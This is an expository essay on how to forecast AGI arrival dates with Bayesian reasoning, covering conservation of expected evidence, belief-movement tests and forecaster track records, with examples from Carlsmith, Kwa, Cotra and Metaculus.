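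Carlsmith illustrates the usual mistake with GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Once it arrives, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate now should be 42%. But GPT-6 frightens them less from a distance, and they put the risk from a scary smart GPT-6 at only 20%. Their overall estimate is then 18%, and it jumps to 50% when GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they expected. In principle, a bettor could exploit this. The person would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. By the time of the sale, they would value the ticket at $50.

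He had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems are built. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

People can sometimes reasonably expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them more confident. This is consistent with the rule because there is a 1% chance that their confidence will drop to zero. People can also expect to raise their estimate of an event that probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any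 waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to become more worried in the same way, but only by a similarly small amount.

For a forecast of AGI by a fixed date, the most likely change in many weeks is a slight fall, because the deadline is closer and AGI still hasn't arrived. A small chance of a large rise balances these falls.

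The main objection to using future reactions as evidence is that they may be less reliable than present ones. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on the plane, so they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith accepts this but generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more. He adds that a future self who is less worried deserves the same trust as one who is more worried.

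Another objection is that the rule can mislead when probabilities are very small. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10<sup>50</sup> and then, a second later, one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The rule implies that this change was almost impossible, but the change only shows that the person had no precise belief to begin with. Carlsmith also warns against letting the rule delay a correction. If an earlier estimate was far too low, the forecaster should move straight to the better one, however unlikely the old estimate made such a move.

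A large revision therefore doesn't prove that someone updated badly, since unlikely evidence sometimes arrives. The rule is more useful before the evidence arrives, when forecasters can check whether their conditional forecasts average to their current forecast.

### Undoing past updates

Forecasters can also work backwards from their current forecast, removing the evidence they say changed their minds to see what belief remains. If they would never have held that belief, either the current forecast or their account of the evidence is wrong.

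Suppose someone in 2026 gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. They also say that language models, reasoning models and agents have together multiplied the odds by 50 since 2016. Dividing the odds by 50 gives a probability of about 0.5% in 2016. If they would have said 10% at the time, evidence that strong should have brought them to about 85% by now. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by only 2.25. The forecaster has to decide whether the 10%, the 20% or the factor of 50 is wrong.

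This check is hardest to pass for people who say that progress has astonished them but still expect AGI to be many decades away. Either they used to think AGI was much further off, or they weren't as surprised as they say. If recent progress was close to what they expected, their view of AI should also predict the next few years well, which other people can test.

The check depends on people honestly recalling their past beliefs, and many only started giving probabilities after recent progress caught their attention. It can also lead to a starting belief that is consistent but useless. For example, someone who spread their probability evenly over the next billion years would give AGI this millennium a one-in-a-million chance, and ordinary amounts of evidence would barely change that forecast.

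### How often a forecast should move

METR's Thomas Kwa argued in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a good forecast of a distant event should change by a percentage point quite often. He was writing about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the same calculation applies to AGI by a fixed date. If a probability starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, it takes 2,500 steps on average:

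$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} = 2500$$

That is almost five changes a week if they are spread evenly over ten years. A forecast that starts at 20% needs 1,600 changes, and one that starts at 1% needs 99.

A commenter named Lawrence objected that the result depends on the size of the steps. With steps of ten points, the average falls from 2,500 to 25. He also gave an example in which one-point changes almost never happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no warning. Each week without a catastrophe then lowers the probability by about a tenth of a point, and the only large change comes if the catastrophe happens.

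The two agreed after discussion that both kinds of model are possible, but that Lawrence's is rarely realistic for a well-informed forecaster because evidence usually arrives before the event. Kwa expects the price in a well-functioning market to move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. He doesn't require the moves to be equal. The American stock market, for example, often moves 1% in a week but 10% only a couple of times a decade.

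The two also agreed that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these off makes their forecasts on near-term questions worse. But they advised against trying to make a small update every week, because reacting to individual news articles is a poor way to think about a forecast.

Psychological evidence supports this caution. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Forecasters who follow AI news every day see a lot of weak evidence, so they may make each revision too large, even if the number of revisions is reasonable. They may also react too little to rare strong evidence, such as METR's November finding.

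### The movement test

Conservation of expected evidence also limits total movement in beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this into a statistical test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

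The proof takes one line. If a probability changes from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

The forecaster knows p in advance, and on average p′ equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In the three-difficulty example, the squared change in the forecast is 0.035 if the milestone arrives and 0.020 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.026. Uncertainty also falls by 0.026 on average, from 0.234 to 0.208. No uncertainty remains once everyone knows whether AGI arrived by the date, so the expected movement from start to finish is 0.234.

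Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence, while too little suggests that they underreact or interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Augenblick and Rabin tested the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement almost equaled the reduction in uncertainty once very rapid price changes were removed.

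The closest application to AGI is *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a 2023 analysis of the public forecasting site Metaculus. For 199 questions about AI, the average movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0219, and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0144. That is about 50% too much movement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 50 of the questions had been resolved, and their average closing date was 2043. Among the 33 AI questions whose accuracy could be compared, forecasts with more excess movement tended to be less accurate. This doesn't show that the movement made them worse, since surprising events cause large changes and are also hard to predict.

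The test has very little power on one person's forecast of AGI. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement, the sum of squared changes, exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time. They think the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. A forecast would have to change by ten points 131 times to reach even that lower figure. The test can never show that a single forecast moved too little, because some kinds of evidence make beliefs drift slowly to the right answer.

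Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. The movement was 0.04, while her uncertainty rose by 0.10 instead of falling. But a forecaster who updates correctly can have up to a 43% chance of going from 15% to 35%, so this revision isn't evidence of poor updating. Greenblatt's forecast for fully automated AI research roughly halved in 2025 and roughly doubled in 2026, which left him about as uncertain as before. One such reversal is unremarkable, but it would become suspicious if it kept happening.

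Dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however erratic, is likely under some set of beliefs. Testing a series of mean dates requires knowing the forecaster's variance, because expected squared movement in the mean equals the expected fall in variance. A forecaster whose belief about the date has a standard deviation of 15 years, and so a variance of 225, could move their mean date by two years 56 times before the squared movements added up to more than that variance. This is one reason for forecasters to publish a full distribution instead of a single year.

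The test also misses some errors completely. At a probability of exactly 50%, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever happens next, so someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. Checking the direction of revisions can catch such errors. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a language model's starting belief predicts which way the model will revise it, which shouldn't happen if the model follows Bayes' rule.

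Random errors in the stated probabilities create movement even without new evidence. If each probability contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² of movement per revision on average. Errors with a standard deviation of about five percentage points add 0.005 per revision, so over five revisions they would add nearly as much movement as the milestone is expected to cause in the example. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) has to account for this when it applies the test to AI agents. Human forecasters have the same problem on days when they feel unusually optimistic or gloomy.

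### When uncertainty should shrink

Since movement is never negative, uncertainty can't increase on average. It can still increase after a particular result, as it does in the example if the milestone arrives.

A forecaster can also become less certain about when AGI will arrive while learning more about how hard it is to build. This can happen when evidence moves the date later, into the years of slower compute growth that one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters pointed to. Suppose a forecaster knows the compute that AGI needs to within a range of two orders of magnitude. If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that range takes 3.3 years. If better evidence halves the range but growth slows to 0.2 orders a year, crossing it takes five years.

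Some uncertainty would remain even if every parameter were known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the software behind AI faster and faster. Improvements arrive at random, and each one raises the rate at which the next arrives. In the model, capability becomes infinite at a finite time, which is where the model breaks down. If the parameters are known, the uncertainty about the time left before the explosion stays a constant fraction of that time, however close the explosion is.

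In one illustration, each doubling of software quality makes the next arrive 1.3 times as fast on average.

| Expected wait for the next doubling | Average time to the explosion | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |

A government that needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months away on average. At that point the explosion would be about two years away.

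Uncertainty about the parameters can make a mean date useless to a forecaster. If the feedback might be only just strong enough to sustain itself, the mean wait for an explosion is infinite, even counting only the cases where one is certain to happen. With one illustrative prior, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years.

Learning the parameters may also take too long to help. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. With doublings like those above and a 5% error rate, their formula suggests roughly eight or nine. By then, about nine tenths of the expected time to the explosion would have passed. This assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both possible growth rates exactly. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers aren't forecasts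 of real AI development.

### Forecasting track records

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, so their record on questions with known answers also matters. If their probability ranges are good, about 10% of results should fall above the 90th percentile. Two or three such results in a row would be a warning, though a weaker one if they concern the same models, because those results aren't independent.

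The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised an early contest of this kind in 2021, with four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best models then scored about 7%. Forecasters predicted that models would reach 52%. Steinhardt found this surprisingly optimistic, but a Google model reached 50.3% years ahead of the forecasters' schedule. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), actual performance in this first round was in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress fell short of the forecasts only on a test of how well vision models resist deliberately misleading images.

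Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for mid-2023. The result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge, fell at the 66th. These forecasts were much better, though two results near the middle are only weak evidence of skill. An Open Philanthropy study of a Metaculus tournament with prize money also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

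Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Like most of the errors in 2021, those on OSWorld and Cybench were underestimates.

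In January 2026, Cotra made forecasts that went beyond benchmarks. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them as of 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
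|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
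| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year. By August there were two clear successes and two arguable ones, so the count alone doesn't show that she was too cautious. The mathematics paper was arguable because AI agents had solved more than a dozen real open questions, but people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves.

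Cotra judged that AI was reaching the tasks about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme events. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. METR and Epoch AI found the same gap between checkable and open-ended work. People whose views she respects had also told her in January that her predictions were too optimistic about AI.

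Another measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that in March 2023 the Metaculus community scored 0.126 across all questions but 0.237 on AI. Metaculus's own method of combining the same forecasters' answers scored 0.168 on AI, which suggests that the forecasters knew more than their simple combined forecast showed.

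All of these records come from questions settled within a few years. At the time, only eight Metaculus questions had forecasts made five years before they were settled. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well has shown that they understand recent trends, but that understanding matters less for AGI if its arrival depends on research judgment or on a slowdown in compute growth after 2030.

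Repeated errors in one direction should still change long-range forecasts. If a forecaster has underestimated progress in most years and expects to do so again next year, conservation of expected evidence requires them to raise their forecast now. The 2025 results suggest that this correction should be smaller than the 2021 contest alone implied.

### When every listed hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses the forecaster has listed. If all of them are wrong, the least bad one can still end up with a probability close to 100%. The forecaster can't detect this from the posterior alone, because the probabilities always add up to one.

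The denominator in Bayes' rule, the probability that the forecaster gave to the observation beforehand, is more informative. A single low value means little, since any sufficiently detailed result is improbable, but a series of them is a warning that the forecasts may be unsound. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for ten independent quantities and six results fall outside. If the ranges were sound, that would happen only 0.6% of the time.

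Another sign is that forecasters keep repairing a hypothesis, such as by postponing a predicted plateau every time growth continues. A combination of results that no hypothesis on the list predicted, such as strong coding with poor research judgment, is also a sign.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for an unknown model from the start. This changes the earlier finding that a result with a 2% chance at every difficulty leaves the forecast alone. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% to "something I haven't thought of" and thinks the result had a 20% chance in that case. The probability of the unknown model rises to

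$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 53\%$$

The AGI forecast now depends mainly on what the forecaster expects if the unknown model is true. If they put the chance of AGI by the date at 20% in that case, the overall forecast is 28%, and if they put it at 60%, the overall forecast is 49%. The probability reserved for an unknown model therefore shows that the listed models have failed, but it gives the forecaster very little guidance on what to believe instead.

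The likelihoods for a catch-all hypothesis, that some unknown model is correct, are also mostly guesswork. An unknown model could produce almost any result, so it should give any particular one a fairly low probability. A forecaster who gives the catch-all a high likelihood after each surprise is choosing the number to fit the result. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* accepts comparisons with a catch-all only when the forecaster also has at least one, and ideally two, concrete hypotheses that explain most of the evidence. A detective who can't imagine how anyone could have committed a murder can't judge how strongly a clue points to a particular suspect.

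Before concluding that a hypothesis has failed, a forecaster should check that they haven't counted one surprise several times. Ten results that each favour a rival hypothesis by 1.5 to 1 multiply to about 58 to 1 if they are independent under each hypothesis. If they all have the same cause, such as one unexpectedly good model, the correct ratio may be close to 1.5 to 1. Similarly, a sick person who gets a false negative on a rapid test is likely to get another from the same kind of test, so a different kind is more informative. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* suggests reviewing any very large combined ratio, because the numbers are probably wrong if no single piece of evidence seemed striking at the time.

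Lifland and Halstead adjust the AI Futures Project's model to try to allow for unknown errors. Halstead's model, for example, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would get the same result by giving 20% weight to an unknown model with chances of 20% and 40%, or 40% weight to one with chances of 45% and 65%. These two versions give the same forecast today but would respond differently to new evidence. If fast progress showed that his own model was sound, his forecast for 2030 would return to 70% in either case, but the second version would need more evidence to get there because it starts with more weight on the unknown model.

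Both forecasters adjusted towards later dates. That is reasonable if they know of specific problems the model leaves out, such as the shortage of training data that Lifland mentions. But unknown errors can just as easily make a forecast too late. The speed-up that METR reported in November 2026 was much larger than the group's model had predicted, so the missing factor sped up progress in that case. A single case doesn't show that the adjustments were wrong, but a forecaster who allows for unknown errors should usually widen the distribution at both ends instead of only moving it later.
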